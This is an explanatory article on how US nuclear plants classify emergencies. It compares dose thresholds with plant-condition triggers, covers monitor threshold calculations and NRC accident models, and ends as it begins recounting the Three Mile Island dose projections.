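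The NRC published its draft endorsement for comment in March 2025 and issued the final guide on 25 September, with no exceptions to the new action levels. Operators who want the new scheme must apply to amend their licences, so plants will probably use different editions for some years. During that time, the same small release could be an Unusual Event at one plant and a routine report at another.

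The NRC proposed a licensing overhaul in July 2026, but the current requirement for a standard scheme of emergency classes and action levels remains in force until a final rule takes effect.

### Fix the place or fix the dose

The NEI dose thresholds all apply at the same receptor point, so the operator compares one projected dose with three numbers. If a plant declares a Site Area Emergency because of projected dose, a county official knows that people at the edge of the site could receive between 100 and 1,000 mrem, and that nobody offsite should need to evacuate yet. But the official has to ask which action level the plant met, because the operator can also declare this class based on the plant's condition, with no release at all.

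A designer could also keep the dose at 1 rem and vary the location. The lowest class would then mean that the projected dose exceeds 1 rem close to the release, the next that it exceeds 1 rem at the edge of the facility, and the highest that it exceeds 1 rem at the edge of the whole site. Every class would refer to a dose at which somebody ought to act, and a higher class would mean that more people ought to act.

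The two designs can classify the same release differently. Suppose the dose falls tenfold each time the distance grows fivefold, and a release gives 1 rem at 200 metres. It then gives 100 mrem at 1 kilometre and 10 mrem at 5 kilometres. If the plant's boundary is 1 kilometre away, the release is at the NEI ladder's threshold for a Site Area Emergency. If the boundary is 5 kilometres away, the release is only at the threshold for an Alert, even though people working 200 metres from it face a dose at which the EPA would evacuate the public. A design with a fixed dose and varying distances would take those workers into account directly.

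For a power plant, there is a stronger case for fixing the place and varying the dose. The operator controls everyone inside the boundary and can move them under the plant's own procedures, so the class mainly has to inform the authorities outside. Thresholds at 1 and 10 per cent of the guide can give those authorities time to prepare before anybody in the county is near 1 rem. If the dose were fixed at 1 rem instead, the lower classes would give the county notice only indirectly, by indicating how far the 1 rem line still was from the boundary.

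Neither design separates large releases from very large ones once the dose at the boundary exceeds the guide. Projections of 1.1 rem and 50 rem at the receptor point both call for a General Emergency, although the first might affect a few farms and the second several towns. At that stage, officials need a map of projected doses as well as the class.

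## How does a control room know that a dose threshold has been reached?

Control room staff can't measure the dose at the site boundary directly, so they estimate it from a radiation monitor on the plant's exhaust, a calculation that uses the day's weather, or readings that a survey team takes offsite. The monitor is the quickest, but engineers calculated its threshold years earlier for assumed weather and an assumed mix of radioactive material. When actual conditions are worse than those assumptions, the true dose can be ten times what the reading implies, so the staff switch to the calculation as soon as a result is ready.

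### Three routes to a declaration

For a General Emergency, any one of the following is enough:

1. A listed effluent monitor stays above its pre-calculated reading for 15 minutes or longer.
2. A dose assessment using actual weather gives more than 1,000 mrem at or beyond the dose receptor point.
3. A field survey at or beyond that point finds more than 1,000 mR per hour, and staff expect the rate to last for at least 60 minutes.

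The Site Area Emergency and the Alert use the same routes, but the threshold doses and dose rates are lower: a tenth of the General Emergency values for a Site Area Emergency and a hundredth for an Alert. The milliroentgen (mR) is an older unit for radiation in air. For the gamma rays that a survey team measures, 1 mR corresponds to roughly 1 mrem.

Under the first route, a brief spike does not start an emergency, but NEI tells the person in charge not to wait out the 15 minutes if the reading will probably last that long. If staff discover a release already under way and can't tell when it began, they assume 15 minutes have passed.

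This waiting period runs at the same time as the 15 minutes the regulations allow for assessing and declaring an emergency. If a reading crosses its threshold at 10:00 and stays there, the declaration is due by 10:15. According to the NRC, the operator must then be able to notify state and local authorities within another 15 minutes, or by 10:30 at the latest.

For a dose assessment, the 15 minutes start only when the result is available. If a calculation begins at 10:00 and takes half an hour, the declaration is due by 10:45. The NRC expects plants to keep people on shift who can finish the calculation in a reasonable time, but NEI gives no figure for this. If there were no monitor thresholds, a slow calculation could delay a declaration without any deadline being missed.

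The field survey will seldom be the first evidence of a release, because monitoring teams normally go out only at a Site Area Emergency. It also measures only part of the dose. The team closes a shield over the detector to block less penetrating radiation, so the reading covers gamma rays reaching the whole body from outside. Suppose a person who spends an hour in the plume receives 400 mrem from outside the body and inhales material that will deliver another 700 mrem over time. The TEDE is 1,100 mrem, above the threshold for a General Emergency, but the instrument shows only about 400 mR per hour.

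NEI's standard wording partly covers this gap by letting staff analyse field samples for the thyroid dose from one hour of inhalation. The NRC's wording for plants that drop the thyroid value omits those samples, so the threshold based on field measurements doesn't account for inhaled material at these plants, and staff have to rely on the dose assessment to cover it.

### Which result counts

Operators use the pre-calculated monitor values only until a dose assessment with actual weather is available. In 2024, NEI added the explanation that the dose projected during an event may be higher or lower than the dose the monitor value represents, because the actual release and weather will differ from those assumed. If the monitor reads above its General Emergency value but the assessment gives 300 mrem, the plant is in a Site Area Emergency.

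This precedence applies only between the monitor and the dose assessment. If the assessment gives 400 mrem while a survey team finds 1,200 mR per hour and expects the rate to last an hour, the survey is enough for a General Emergency. The operator declares the highest class for which any action level is met, so two results at the Alert level still make only an Alert.

The dose calculation can also arrive too late to prevent an unnecessary General Emergency. If the operator declares one at 10:15 based on the monitor reading and the calculation gives 300 mrem at 10:30, the first instructions to the public may already be going out. NEI's 2012 edition recommended keeping a General Emergency in force until the operator could end it and begin recovery, without stepping down to a lower class. (The 2024 edition dropped the table containing this advice after users called it unhelpful.) NEI says the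 15-minute assessment period is not a grace period, though an operator might be tempted to wait for the calculation before declaring an emergency that is hard to reverse.

Staff also cannot use a monitor reading for classification once they know that isolating the release path has stopped the flow past the monitor. The threshold is based on an open path to the environment, and gas trapped beside the detector can keep the reading high after the release has ended.

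Isolating the release path doesn't affect gas that has already escaped. Suppose gas escapes at ten times the General Emergency rate, enough to give 10 rem in an hour at the boundary, and staff stop the release after ten minutes. The monitor's reading is above its threshold for less than 15 minutes and is no longer valid once the path is isolated, but people under the plume could still receive about 1.7 rem. The dose assessment is the method most likely to catch a short, intense release like this one.

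Staff must confirm any reading before acting on it, for example by checking the instrument or comparing the reading with another, and must do so quickly enough to declare an emergency on time. If a threshold seems about to be met, the person in charge may declare early, and NEI recommends classifying the event as if the threshold had already been met.

### From a dose to a monitor reading

To set a monitor threshold, engineers start with the formula for projecting a dose:

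dose = release rate × χ/Q × dose factor × time

The release rate is measured in curies (Ci) per second. A curie is the amount of radioactive material in which 37 billion atoms decay every second. The dispersion factor, χ/Q, is the concentration in air at the receptor point divided by the release rate, and is measured in seconds per cubic metre. A small value means the air has diluted the plume a great deal. The dose factor is the dose a person receives per hour in air containing one curie per cubic metre.

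Engineers know the dose they want the threshold to represent, so they solve for the release rate:

release rate = dose ÷ (χ/Q × dose factor × time)

Here is an illustrative example, with round numbers that do not come from any particular plant. The dose is 1 rem, χ/Q is 1×10⁻⁵ s/m³, the dose factor is 200 rem per hour in 1 Ci/m³, and the exposure lasts one hour:

1 ÷ (0.00001 × 200 × 1) = 500 Ci/s

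The monitor measures concentration in the stack. If the stack discharges 50 cubic metres of air per second, 500 Ci/s corresponds to 10 Ci/m³, which equals 10 microcuries per cubic centimetre (µCi/cm³). The thresholds are therefore 10 µCi/cm³ for a General Emergency, 1 µCi/cm³ for a Site Area Emergency and 0.1 µCi/cm³ for an Alert.

The thresholds keep this tenfold spacing because engineers following the guidance use the same assumed weather and mix of material for all three classes. They can take both from the manual that governs the plant's routine discharges or from its emergency dose model.

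During an event, staff run the formula forwards. Palisades Nuclear Plant's *Estimate of Offsite Dose* (1983), an old procedure from a plant in Michigan, sets out the steps for doing it by hand:

1. Read the stack monitor, subtract the reading from before the release, and convert the difference to a concentration.
2. Multiply by the air flow in the stack to get the release rate.
3. Take wind speed, wind direction and the temperature difference between two heights from the weather tower. The temperature difference indicates how strongly the air is mixing.
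4. Lay a transparent plot of the plume over a map to find χ/Q at the boundary and in nearby towns.
5. Multiply by the dose factor and the duration.

Plants now use software to determine whether a dose threshold has been reached. At Palisades, if the weather tower failed, staff could telephone a computer service for the latest weather observations from nearby Benton Harbor.

Palisades used a dose factor of 430 for the whole body and assumed a two-hour release. With the χ/Q from the example above, 1 rem would then correspond to about 116 Ci/s, less than a quarter of the earlier 500 Ci/s. Two plants using the same formula can therefore have monitor thresholds that differ severalfold for the same dose.

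### When the weather or the mix is different

On a still night, the plume spreads much less than it does on a windy afternoon. Suppose χ/Q is 1×10⁻⁴ instead of the assumed 1×10⁻⁵. A release at the Site Area Emergency reading, 50 Ci/s, then gives

50 × 0.0001 × 200 × 1 = 1 rem

The monitor indicates a Site Area Emergency, but people at the site boundary face a dose high enough for a General Emergency. Emergency crews would be at their stations, but this reading alone would not trigger protective actions for the public.

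A wrong assumption about the mix of isotopes can cause an error of similar size. A gas monitor in the stack responds mainly to noble gases, while much of the inhaled dose comes from iodine and radioactive particles. Palisades Nuclear Plant estimated the iodine release as one thousandth of the noble gas release. If the true proportion were one hundredth, the thyroid dose would be ten times the estimate, but the noble gas reading would be the same.

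The error in the whole-body dose is usually smaller, because noble gases contribute to it too. Suppose noble gases account for 150 of the 200 rem per hour in the example, and iodine, at one thousandth of the gas, accounts for the other 50. Ten times as much iodine would raise the dose factor to 650, slightly more than three times the assumed value. A tenfold error would require almost 40 times as much iodine. If filters caught nearly all the iodine, the dose factor would fall to about 150, and the dose estimated from the monitor would be a third too high.

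The table shows the dose at the boundary after one hour at each threshold. The numbers are illustrative, like the example behind them.

| Conditions | Alert reading (0.1 µCi/cm³) | Site Area reading (1 µCi/cm³) | General Emergency reading (10 µCi/cm³) |
|---|---|---|---|
| As assumed | 0.01 rem | 0.1 rem | 1 rem |
| Strong mixing, χ/Q a fifth of the assumed value | 0.002 rem | 0.02 rem | 0.2 rem |
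| Ten times the assumed iodine | 0.03 rem | 0.3 rem | 3.3 rem |
| Still air, χ/Q ten times the assumed value | 0.1 rem | 1 rem | 10 rem |
| Still air and ten times the iodine | 0.3 rem | 3.3 rem | 33 rem |

In the last row, the dose passes 1 rem at a monitor reading of about 0.3 µCi/cm³, which is only high enough for an Alert. Two errors in the same direction can combine to more than a factor of ten, the step between one class and the next.

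The size of a release also depends on air flow. If a fan fails and the flow in the stack drops by half, the same concentration means half the release. Palisades staff therefore read the flow from a chart recorder, but a fixed concentration threshold does not account for changes in flow.

Engineers could allow for still air by assuming it when they set the thresholds. In the example, this would lower the General Emergency threshold from 10 to 1 µCi/cm³. In ordinary weather, the plant would then declare a General Emergency at a dose of 0.1 rem, and officials might move people who would have been safer at home. A false Site Area Emergency does much less harm, so it would make sense to assume pessimistic weather for the lower classes and typical weather for the highest. The guidance rules this out because it calls for the same assumptions throughout. Using the same assumptions keeps the classes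 in order, but the plant must accept either more false General Emergencies or less warning on still nights.

The better remedy is to finish the dose assessment quickly, since it replaces the assumed weather with measurements. It corrects the assumed mix only if staff have some evidence of what is escaping. At Palisades, a survey team could provide this by measuring the iodine concentration in the air. Staff then divided that concentration by χ/Q at the same spot to get the iodine release rate. The procedure describes this method as more accurate than the one-thousandth rule.

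### One hour or four days

The monitor thresholds assume one hour of exposure, and the field survey threshold requires a dose rate that will last at least an hour. The developer notes give no reason for choosing an hour. The protective action guide counts four days of exposure, including exposure to material on the ground.

A long release at a moderate rate can therefore exceed the guide without reaching the monitor threshold. In the example, a steady reading of 5 µCi/cm³ gives 0.5 rem per hour at the boundary, half the General Emergency rate, so the dose reaches 1.5 rem after three hours. The monitor reading still corresponds to a Site Area Emergency, as does a field survey reading of 500 mR per hour.

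The projected dose can also be too high. A release at one and a half times the General Emergency rate gives only 0.5 rem if it stops after 20 minutes, but by then the monitor will have been above its threshold long enough to require a declaration.

The dose assessment can correct both errors because its action level sets no exposure period. Staff can multiply the dose rate by the time they expect the release to last and add the dose from the ground. The EPA allows them to ignore any source of exposure that contributes less than about 10 per cent of the total. If they expect the moderate release to last three hours, they project 1.5 rem and declare a General Emergency near the start, before anyone has received 1 rem.

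The correction depends on an accurate estimate of how long the release will last. With the two-hour duration that Palisades Nuclear Plant assumed, the same release gives a dose of exactly 1 rem, which is not above the threshold. Staff would have to notice that the release was continuing and recalculate. Palisades repeated the monitor readings about every 15 minutes and reviewed the data at least every half hour. It updated the calculation if the release rate rose, the wind slowed, the air began to mix differently, or the plume moved to other parts of the map.

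The duration of a release is harder to estimate than the wind is to measure, because it depends on what happens inside the plant. A release through a valve that staff can close may last minutes. If radioactive material escapes through a hole in the containment, staff may not know when the release will end. In that case, the cautious course is to assume several hours and revise the figure later.

### Readings that the instrument cannot show

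A calculated threshold is useless if the monitor cannot display it. Three plants mistakenly set such thresholds, according to the NRC's *Emergency Action Level Thresholds Outside the Range of Radiation Monitors* (2013).

New schemes submitted in 2005 for Kewaunee, in Wisconsin, and Prairie Island, in Minnesota, set Alert thresholds at least ten times higher than some monitors could display. Kewaunee operated with the wrong values for about two years. At Crystal River, in Florida, a 2010 revision put the General Emergency thresholds beyond the usable range of the monitors on two buildings. One of those monitors was also inaccurate above two thirds of its scale and would have started purging automatically before reaching the threshold. Purging flushes the gas out of the detector, so the reading could have dropped during a severe release.

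The NRC found a violation at each plant. The operators' own investigations generally blamed poor control of the threshold calculations and poor training. The people responsible had done the arithmetic without understanding how the monitors worked. No emergency exposed the errors, but the NRC thought those at Kewaunee could have delayed an Alert. The agency had warned plants about similar problems in 2005, the same year two of the three submitted their faulty schemes. Three cases are too few to show how common the mistake was, but they show that it can go unnoticed for years, because the readings involved never occur in normal operation.

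Current guidance tells engineers to check a monitor's range and any automatic features before they set a threshold. If the calculated value is near the top of the monitor's scale, they can set the threshold at 90 to 95 per cent of the highest accurate reading. If the calculated value is more than about 110 per cent of that reading, they may leave the monitor out and find another indication.

In the illustrative example, the calculated General Emergency value is 10 µCi/cm³. If the monitor is accurate up to 9.5, the calculated value is about 105 per cent of that limit, so engineers could use a threshold between 8.6 and 9.0, which corresponds to a dose of about 0.9 rem. The plant would declare slightly early, which is acceptable because staff could trust the reading. If the monitor were accurate only up to 5, the calculated value would be twice the limit. Lowering the threshold to fit the monitor's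 range would trigger a General Emergency at less than half the intended dose, so a different instrument would be the better choice.

An off-scale monitor can also weaken the dose assessment, which often takes its release rate from the same instrument. At Palisades, if both stack gas monitors went off scale, staff switched to a separate method. If a steam generator tube ruptured, letting reactor coolant leak into the steam system, and the steam monitor showed nothing, they could estimate the release from the amount of coolant lost. In 2024, NEI added a section on past problems with instruments used for dose projections, in which it told engineers to verify that plants calibrate and maintain them. The NRC has also reported that some effluent monitors were out of service for long periods, which affected the plants' ability to carry out their emergency plans.

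### Live projections and monitors at the fence

Some plants have computers that continuously project offsite doses, or fixed radiation monitors around the perimeter. Either could shorten how long the control room relies on assumed weather, but the standard action levels don't use them.

The NRC says that many operators don't have these systems. Where they exist, they may fall outside the plant's technical specifications, the part of the licence that sets conditions on important equipment. Operators may not maintain perimeter monitors as carefully as plant equipment, and environmental conditions can affect their readings. An operator may ask to use either system in its own action levels, and the NRC decides case by case.

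The concern about maintenance is more convincing than the one about background radiation. Natural background is around 0.01 mR per hour, a thousandth of the Alert level for a field survey, so ordinary variation is very unlikely to cause a false declaration. A poorly maintained detector that failed during a storm could cause a false declaration or miss a real release. Fixed monitors can also miss a narrow plume that passes between them, so a low reading at the fence is weak evidence that the dose is low everywhere.

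A live projection replaces the assumed weather with current measurements, but it still needs a release rate, a mix of isotopes and a duration. If gas escapes through a path with no monitor, the program has no measured release and may show a low dose even when its weather data are perfect. A plant with well-maintained equipment still has good reason to ask the NRC to approve a live projection, because the weather alone can change the dose tenfold and the computer can account for it within minutes.

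## Why are emergencies also declared on plant conditions, before any release?

Evacuating the people around a nuclear plant takes several hours, and nobody can predict when a damaged plant will start to leak. If operators waited until the projected dose passed 1 rem, many people could still be at home or on the road when the plume arrived. Most severe accidents give earlier signs, such as a long power failure or damaged fuel, and operators can declare a General Emergency on those signs alone. The drawback is that some communities will evacuate for accidents that staff later stop.

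Three barriers keep radioactive material away from the public: the metal cladding around the fuel, the boundary of the coolant system (the reactor vessel and its pipes), and the containment. Under the industry's guidance, a plant that has lost two of them and may lose the third is in a General Emergency. Suppose a pipe breaks and the coolant drains out, the fuel overheats until its cladding splits, and pressure in the containment nears its limit. The operator then declares a General Emergency, even though the containment is still holding and the offsite dose is zero.

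### A blackout at Peach Bottom

The NRC's *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses (SOARCA) Report* (2012) models severe accidents at two plants, Peach Bottom in Pennsylvania and Surry in Virginia. The most likely accident it covers at both plants is a long-term station blackout, in which the plant loses all alternating current, from the grid and from its own generators, and has only its batteries until they run down. In the version used here, staff fail to take the measures that would have saved the core.

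A companion volume, the NRC's *State-of-the-Art Reactor Consequence Analyses Project* (2013), sets out the emergency response at Peach Bottom. The operator declares a Site Area Emergency 15 minutes after the power fails. The NRC assumes that by 45 minutes staff have concluded that grid power will not return within two hours, which is a General Emergency under the plant's action levels. Sirens sound 45 minutes later. Most people spend the next hour indoors preparing to leave, and then go. The fuel starts to fail about 9 hours into the accident, and the release begins at about 20 hours.

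The table compares that threshold with two later ones. Its first row follows the NRC's timeline, and the other rows apply the same intervals to later declarations. Times are in hours and minutes after the loss of power.

| What triggers the General Emergency | Declared | Sirens | 90% evacuated | All evacuated | Last departure compared with the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid power not expected within two hours | 0:45 | 1:30 | 5:45 | 6:45 | about 13 hours before |
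| Fuel damage | 9:00 | 9:45 | 14:00 | 15:00 | 5 hours before |
| Projected dose above 1 rem | 20:00 | 20:45 | 25:00 | 26:00 | 6 hours after |

The time in the last row is approximate. A dose threshold depends on a release, so the row uses the time when the release begins. Leakage before the containment fails could make the 1 rem projection earlier, and a slow start to the release could make it later. Neither is likely to close the 19-hour gap between the first threshold and the last.

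The last row overstates how badly a scheme based only on dose would perform, because no county would wait through a 20-hour blackout for a dose projection. But officials who moved people earlier would be acting on the state of the plant, with no agreed threshold for when to do so. The lower dose thresholds, at 10 and 100 mrem, wouldn't help much, because they also require a release.

In the model, a Site Area Emergency also lets schools start evacuating half an hour sooner once a General Emergency is declared. In the long blackout, school buses get ready during the Site Area Emergency, and children start leaving 15 minutes after the General Emergency. In a faster blackout that begins as a General Emergency, the buses have no time to get ready beforehand, and children start leaving after 45 minutes.

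That faster accident leaves a much smaller margin between evacuation and release. The plant also loses its batteries, so operators can't tell whether water still covers the fuel. Under Peach Bottom's action levels, this is immediately a General Emergency. If staff also fail to start a steam-driven cooling pump by hand, the fuel begins to fail after 1 hour and the release starts after 8 hours. The last evacuees leave at about 6 hours 15 minutes, less than two hours before the release.

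These timetables assume undamaged roads, although the NRC expects a large earthquake to cause many such blackouts. In a separate analysis, it assumed that long-span bridges near the plants would collapse and that, where sirens had failed, emergency workers would warn people by loudspeaker or at their doors. A 13-hour margin could probably absorb the resulting delays, but a two-hour margin might not.

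All the times above are for the zone within 10 miles of the plant. Clearing the ring between 10 and 20 miles would take about 19 hours, with heavy congestion around Lancaster and the Maryland suburbs to the south. Even if the emergency were declared at 45 minutes, the last people in that ring would leave about half an hour after the release began.

### How long will the containment hold?

An operator who sees that the fuel is failing still doesn't know how much time is left. The table shows the NRC's results for accidents in which the measures to save the core or limit the release fail.

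| Accident | Fuel damage begins (hours) | Release begins (hours) | Time between (hours) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peach Bottom, long blackout | 9 | 20 | 11 |
| Peach Bottom, fast blackout, pump started by hand | 7 | 17 | 10 |
| Peach Bottom, fast blackout, no pump | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Surry, long blackout | 16 | 45 | 29 |
| Surry, fast blackout | 3 | 25 | 22 |
| Surry, fast blackout with a ruptured steam generator tube | 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 |
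| Surry, coolant lost through a connected system outside the containment | 13 | 13 | 0 |

The interval ranges from zero to more than a day. Two of the Surry accidents are identical until a tube bursts in one of them, which cuts the notice from 22 hours to half an hour. The interval also depends on the containment's design. Sequoyah, in Tennessee, has an ice condenser containment, which uses stored ice to condense steam and so has a relatively low design pressure. It relies on igniters to burn off hydrogen before too much builds up. Bixler, Dennis and colleagues note in *Sequoyah SOARCA Uncertainty Analysis of a STSBO Accident* that these features could make the containment fail early if hydrogen burns during a severe accident.

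Estimates of the size of a release have also fallen a great deal as the models have improved. In the worst case of a 1982 NRC study of reactor sites, the containment failed after an hour and a half and 45 per cent of the core's iodine escaped. Thirty years later, the NRC estimated that 1 to 2 per cent of the iodine would escape in the most important accidents and 10 to 15 per cent in rarer, more severe ones. For caesium, the figure fell from 67 per cent to 2 per cent or less. Better knowledge explains only part of the drop, because the newer study concentrated on likelier accidents and the older one made simple, pessimistic assumptions.

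The condition "grid power will not return within two hours" would have meant the same thing in 1982 and 2012, unlike a rule that told operators to declare an emergency when they forecast a large release. Operators would still have to predict whether power will return in time, but they can make that judgement by telephoning the grid operator.

### Why keep the dose thresholds?

In the last two Surry accidents, radioactive gas bypasses the containment. The building can be intact and its pressure normal while material escapes through a steam line or a pipe in another building. Staff who recognise the bypass can count the containment as lost. If they miss it, the first sign of the release may come from an exhaust monitor or a survey team outside.

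The size of a release is also hard to judge from the barriers. When the steam generator tube ruptures at Surry, a path to the outdoors opens early, but a larger pipe inside the containment soon fails too, so most of the radioactive material stays in the building and the release is small. Counting failed barriers would suggest a much larger release, and county officials would need a dose estimate to know how far the danger extends.

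Dose thresholds cover events that plant conditions alone would misclassify, and they also provide what the NRC calls "classification diversity". The NRC adds that in many of the accidents plants analyse for their licences, the class will depend on how much radioactivity escapes, because the number of barriers challenged doesn't distinguish these accidents from one another. For example, if a crane drops a fuel assembly during refuelling, the cladding may split even though nothing is wrong with the reactor itself.

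Field measurements also have the advantage of not depending on the plant's instruments. Thresholds for plant conditions rely mostly on those instruments, which an accident can disable, as in the fast blackout where operators can no longer read the water level. A survey team carries its own battery-powered detector. If the team measures 1,200 mR per hour at the fence while the plant's instruments suggest that the core is safe, the operator has good reason to distrust the instruments.

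Dose becomes more useful as the accident goes on. In the NRC's model, plant conditions trigger the evacuation within 10 miles, but people farther out are ordered to move only where projected doses call for it. Dose criteria also determine when evacuees may go home. For people living within 10 miles of Peach Bottom, 99 per cent of the cancer risk from the long blackout comes from radiation after they return, because the early evacuation removes nearly all of the other risk.

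The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) also separates the dose that justifies an action from the quantity that responders use to trigger it. Its *Criteria for Use in Preparedness and Response* (2011) gives governments numerical "generic criteria" for protective actions and derives "operational criteria" from some of them. A tier whose trigger is derived from dose in this way is still consequence-defined, as is one triggered by a stack monitor reading. Each country decides whether to adopt the guide's recommendations.

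### Do conditions in the same class carry the same risk?

Two plants that declare an Alert at 10 mrem have at least projected the same dose. An Alert for a toxic gas leak is harder to compare with one for the loss of all but one source of power. The experts who wrote the action levels ranked such conditions by experience and engineering judgement, without systematically calculating the risk of each.

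The NRC's *Risk Informing Emergency Preparedness Oversight* (2013) was the first attempt to check that ranking with probabilistic risk assessment, which uses the failure rates of equipment and people to estimate how likely an accident is. It covered 15 types of action level at Peach Bottom and 14 each at Surry and Sequoyah. For each one, the analysts calculated the conditional core damage probability, which is the chance of core damage once the threshold has been met.

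They used a computer model of the plant and assumed that the event that starts the accident, such as a loss of grid power, had happened and that any equipment the action level describes as broken had failed. They left everything else at its usual reliability. The model then added up the probabilities of the combinations of further failures that would damage the core.

On the whole, the risk rose with the class. From the results, the analysts drew up a range for each:

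| Class | Chance of core damage once the threshold is met |
|---|---|
| Unusual Event | below 1 in 100,000 |
| Alert | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000 |
| Site Area Emergency | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 |
| General Emergency | above 1 in 10 |

Most action levels fit the ranges, but this proves little because the ranges come from the results themselves. The action levels that don't fit are more informative.

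| Condition | Class at the time | Result | Change to consider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of all vital direct-current power | Site Area Emergency | above the range at all three plants | raise to General Emergency, perhaps after two hours |
| Toxic or flammable gas blocks access to a vital area | Alert | far below the range at all three | lower or delete |
| Loss of safety alarms in the control room during a disturbance | Alert | below the range at all three | lower |
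| Automatic shutdown fails but staff shut the reactor down by hand | Alert | below the range for simple disturbances at all three | lower, except where reactor power could surge at plants like Surry and Sequoyah |
| Loss of all alternating and direct current together | no action level of its own | core damage likely if it lasts | make it a General Emergency |

At Peach Bottom, the failed automatic shutdown gave about a 1 in 13 million chance of core damage, more than 100 times below the bottom of the Alert range. Another condition classed as an Alert there may deserve a higher class. It applies when one more failure would leave the plant without alternating current, which the scheme takes to mean that only one power source is left. But Peach Bottom needs two emergency diesel generators for a stable shutdown. If only one is running and no other power source is restored for several hours, the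 core could be damaged while the plant is still at Alert. The NRC thought a prolonged case of this kind could justify either of the two highest classes.

So the classes are in the right order, but conditions within a class can carry very different risks. The Alert and Site Area Emergency ranges each span a factor of 100, while the dose thresholds rise by a factor of ten from one class to the next. The risk at the same action level can also differ between plants by up to a factor of 100 and still fall within the class's range. A county official who hears "Alert" therefore learns little about how likely core damage is.

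Some of the exceptions may reflect weaknesses in the model. It doesn't account for staff restoring direct-current power or operating the breakers by hand, so it probably overstates the danger of losing that power. The chance of core damage also leaves out what happens to the containment, and hence to the public. The study covered only malfunctions inside the plant during full-power operation. It tested neither the three-barrier rule nor the dose thresholds, so it can't show which kind of threshold predicts harm better.

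The NRC warned against reclassifying conditions on this number alone. Losing grid power may never damage the core if the emergency generators start, but it tests the operators and removes a layer of safety, and declaring an Unusual Event alerts others. That is a fair defence of the lowest class, because declaring it causes little disruption, but it would be a poor defence of a General Emergency, which sends people out of their homes.

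### Evacuating for an accident that stops

Many accidents that pass a plant-condition threshold will end without a release. In the NRC's study, when staff used their emergency measures as planned, four of six cases ended with no core damage. Portable pumps and generators were especially helpful in the blackouts. The NRC did not estimate how often such measures would succeed, so the study gives no false alarm rate.

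People near the plant would evacuate in much the same way in either case. The NRC points out that officials start protective actions when the operator notifies them, before staff have carried out the measures that might save the core. In the modeled long blackout at Peach Bottom, about 43,000 people within 10 miles would leave. The model also includes nearly 83,000 people who leave without being told to, a fifth of those living between 10 and 20 miles away. At the EPA's old figure of $185 a person, evacuating both groups would cost about $23 million.

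Whether this is worthwhile depends on how often the condition leads to a release. As an illustration, take the bottom of the General Emergency range, a 1 in 10 chance of core damage. Suppose half of those accidents go on to release enough to give people who stay 2 rem:

0.1 × 0.5 × 2 rem = 0.1 rem of expected dose avoided

A dose of 0.1 rem carries a 3 in 100,000 risk of fatal cancer by the EPA's coefficient, three times the 1 in 100,000 risk assumed earlier for evacuation. Leaving is therefore the better choice, even though 19 out of 20 such evacuations would turn out to be unnecessary. At the bottom of the Site Area Emergency range, the expected dose is 0.001 rem, and evacuating would be about 30 times as dangerous as staying. That level of risk justifies preparing buses but not evacuating people.

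The comparison is different for people in poor health. Many nursing home residents died after being evacuated at Fukushima, so a risk of 1 in 100,000 is not a safe assumption for this group. Early notice still helps them because it gives homes time to prepare the move. In the Peach Bottom model, patients and residents shelter until 5 hours 45 minutes. In the long blackout, they could wait for signs of fuel damage at 9 hours and still have 11 hours to get away, if there was no bypass.

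Officials can also reduce the disruption from a false alarm by evacuating a smaller area first. Pennsylvania evacuates the full 10-mile circle, which covers 314 square miles. At Surry, officials following federal guidance would probably start with everyone within 2 miles and people up to 5 miles downwind. This area is about 29 square miles if the downwind part is a 90-degree wedge. If the wind changed, officials might have to organise a second evacuation, but a plant-condition threshold usually gives them some hours to do so.

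False alarms in the lower classes are less disruptive, though they still take up attention. Many plants have declared an Alert because a fire suppression system went off by mistake and filled a room with halon or carbon dioxide. Calculations for the three pilot plants suggest that such toxic gas adds very little to the chance of core damage. At Peach Bottom, sirens also sound for a Site Area Emergency, and the NRC expects some residents to leave when they hear them, one class earlier than planners intended.

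## How well have dose projections worked in real accidents?

Early dose projections have a poor record. On the first morning of the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, an engineer projected a dose rate more than 10,000 times what survey teams then measured. At Fukushima in 2011, Japan's forecasting system had no reliable figure for the size of the release, and American officials had to assume one. The arithmetic was mostly sound. The largest errors came from estimating the size of the release, which nobody could measure at the time. In a severe accident, even a very large error of this kind may not change the emergency class, but it can greatly change the recommended evacuation distance.

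### The projection for Goldsboro

Three Mile Island is in the Susquehanna River in Pennsylvania, across from the town of Goldsboro. On 28 March 1979, one of its two reactors lost cooling and much of the fuel failed. The operator announced a Site Emergency at 06:55 and a General Emergency at 07:24. Howard Crawford, a nuclear engineer, calculated the likely offsite dose rate, which he had practised doing in drills for two years.

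NRC investigators retraced his work in a 1980 draft report, which Bernabei, a lawyer for the campaign group Three Mile Island Alert, later filed in a licensing case. Crawford's calculation sheet carries the time 07:44. He started from a radiation monitor in the dome of the reactor building, which apparently read about 300 R per hour, and estimated a release of 1,325 Ci/s. With a χ/Q of 2.5×10⁻⁴ s/m³, the concentration in the air at Goldsboro came to

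1,325 × 0.00025 = 0.33 Ci/m³

and the dose rate to 10 R (10,000 mR) per hour. That is ten times the level at which a field survey would now lead to a General Emergency. Crawford also remembered an earlier result of 40 R per hour, but the investigators found no record of it.

At 07:46, a team just west of the reactor building, downwind in a light wind, measured less than 1 mR per hour. Another team found the same in Goldsboro at about 08:30, and a third reported a similar reading at about 09:40.

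Richard Dubiel, who supervised radiation protection at the plant, thought Crawford had calculated correctly from bad inputs. He believed the dome monitor read far too high. The procedure also assumed a building pressure of 55 pounds, when the actual pressure was one or two. If leakage is proportional to pressure, correcting the pressure lowers the projection to between 180 and 360 mR per hour. That is still at least 180 times the measured rate, so the dome monitor or the assumed leak size must explain the remaining difference.

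The dome monitor measured radiation from material still inside the building. Crawford's procedure turned that reading into an offsite dose by assuming a leak, so his result was closer to a forecast of a possible dose than an estimate of the actual one.

The company gave the projection to Pennsylvania's radiation bureau and said a survey had found nothing in Goldsboro, although no team had yet taken a reading there. The bureau then told civil defence officials, still before 08:00, to hold off on evacuating the town. The decision not to evacuate turned out to be right, but it was based partly on the false survey report.

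The investigators agreed that the one genuine reading, taken beside the building, showed a smaller release than calculated. But they didn't think it showed that the danger had passed, because the building still held perhaps 300 million curies of radioactive material. They also thought the Goldsboro surveys would have come too late if the release had been real.

### Two readings of 1,200

Two days later, a measurement happened to match a calculation, and NRC officials recommended an evacuation. The account in Three Mile Island Alert's *The Nuclear Accident at Three Mile Island* comes from the report of the presidential commission on the accident.

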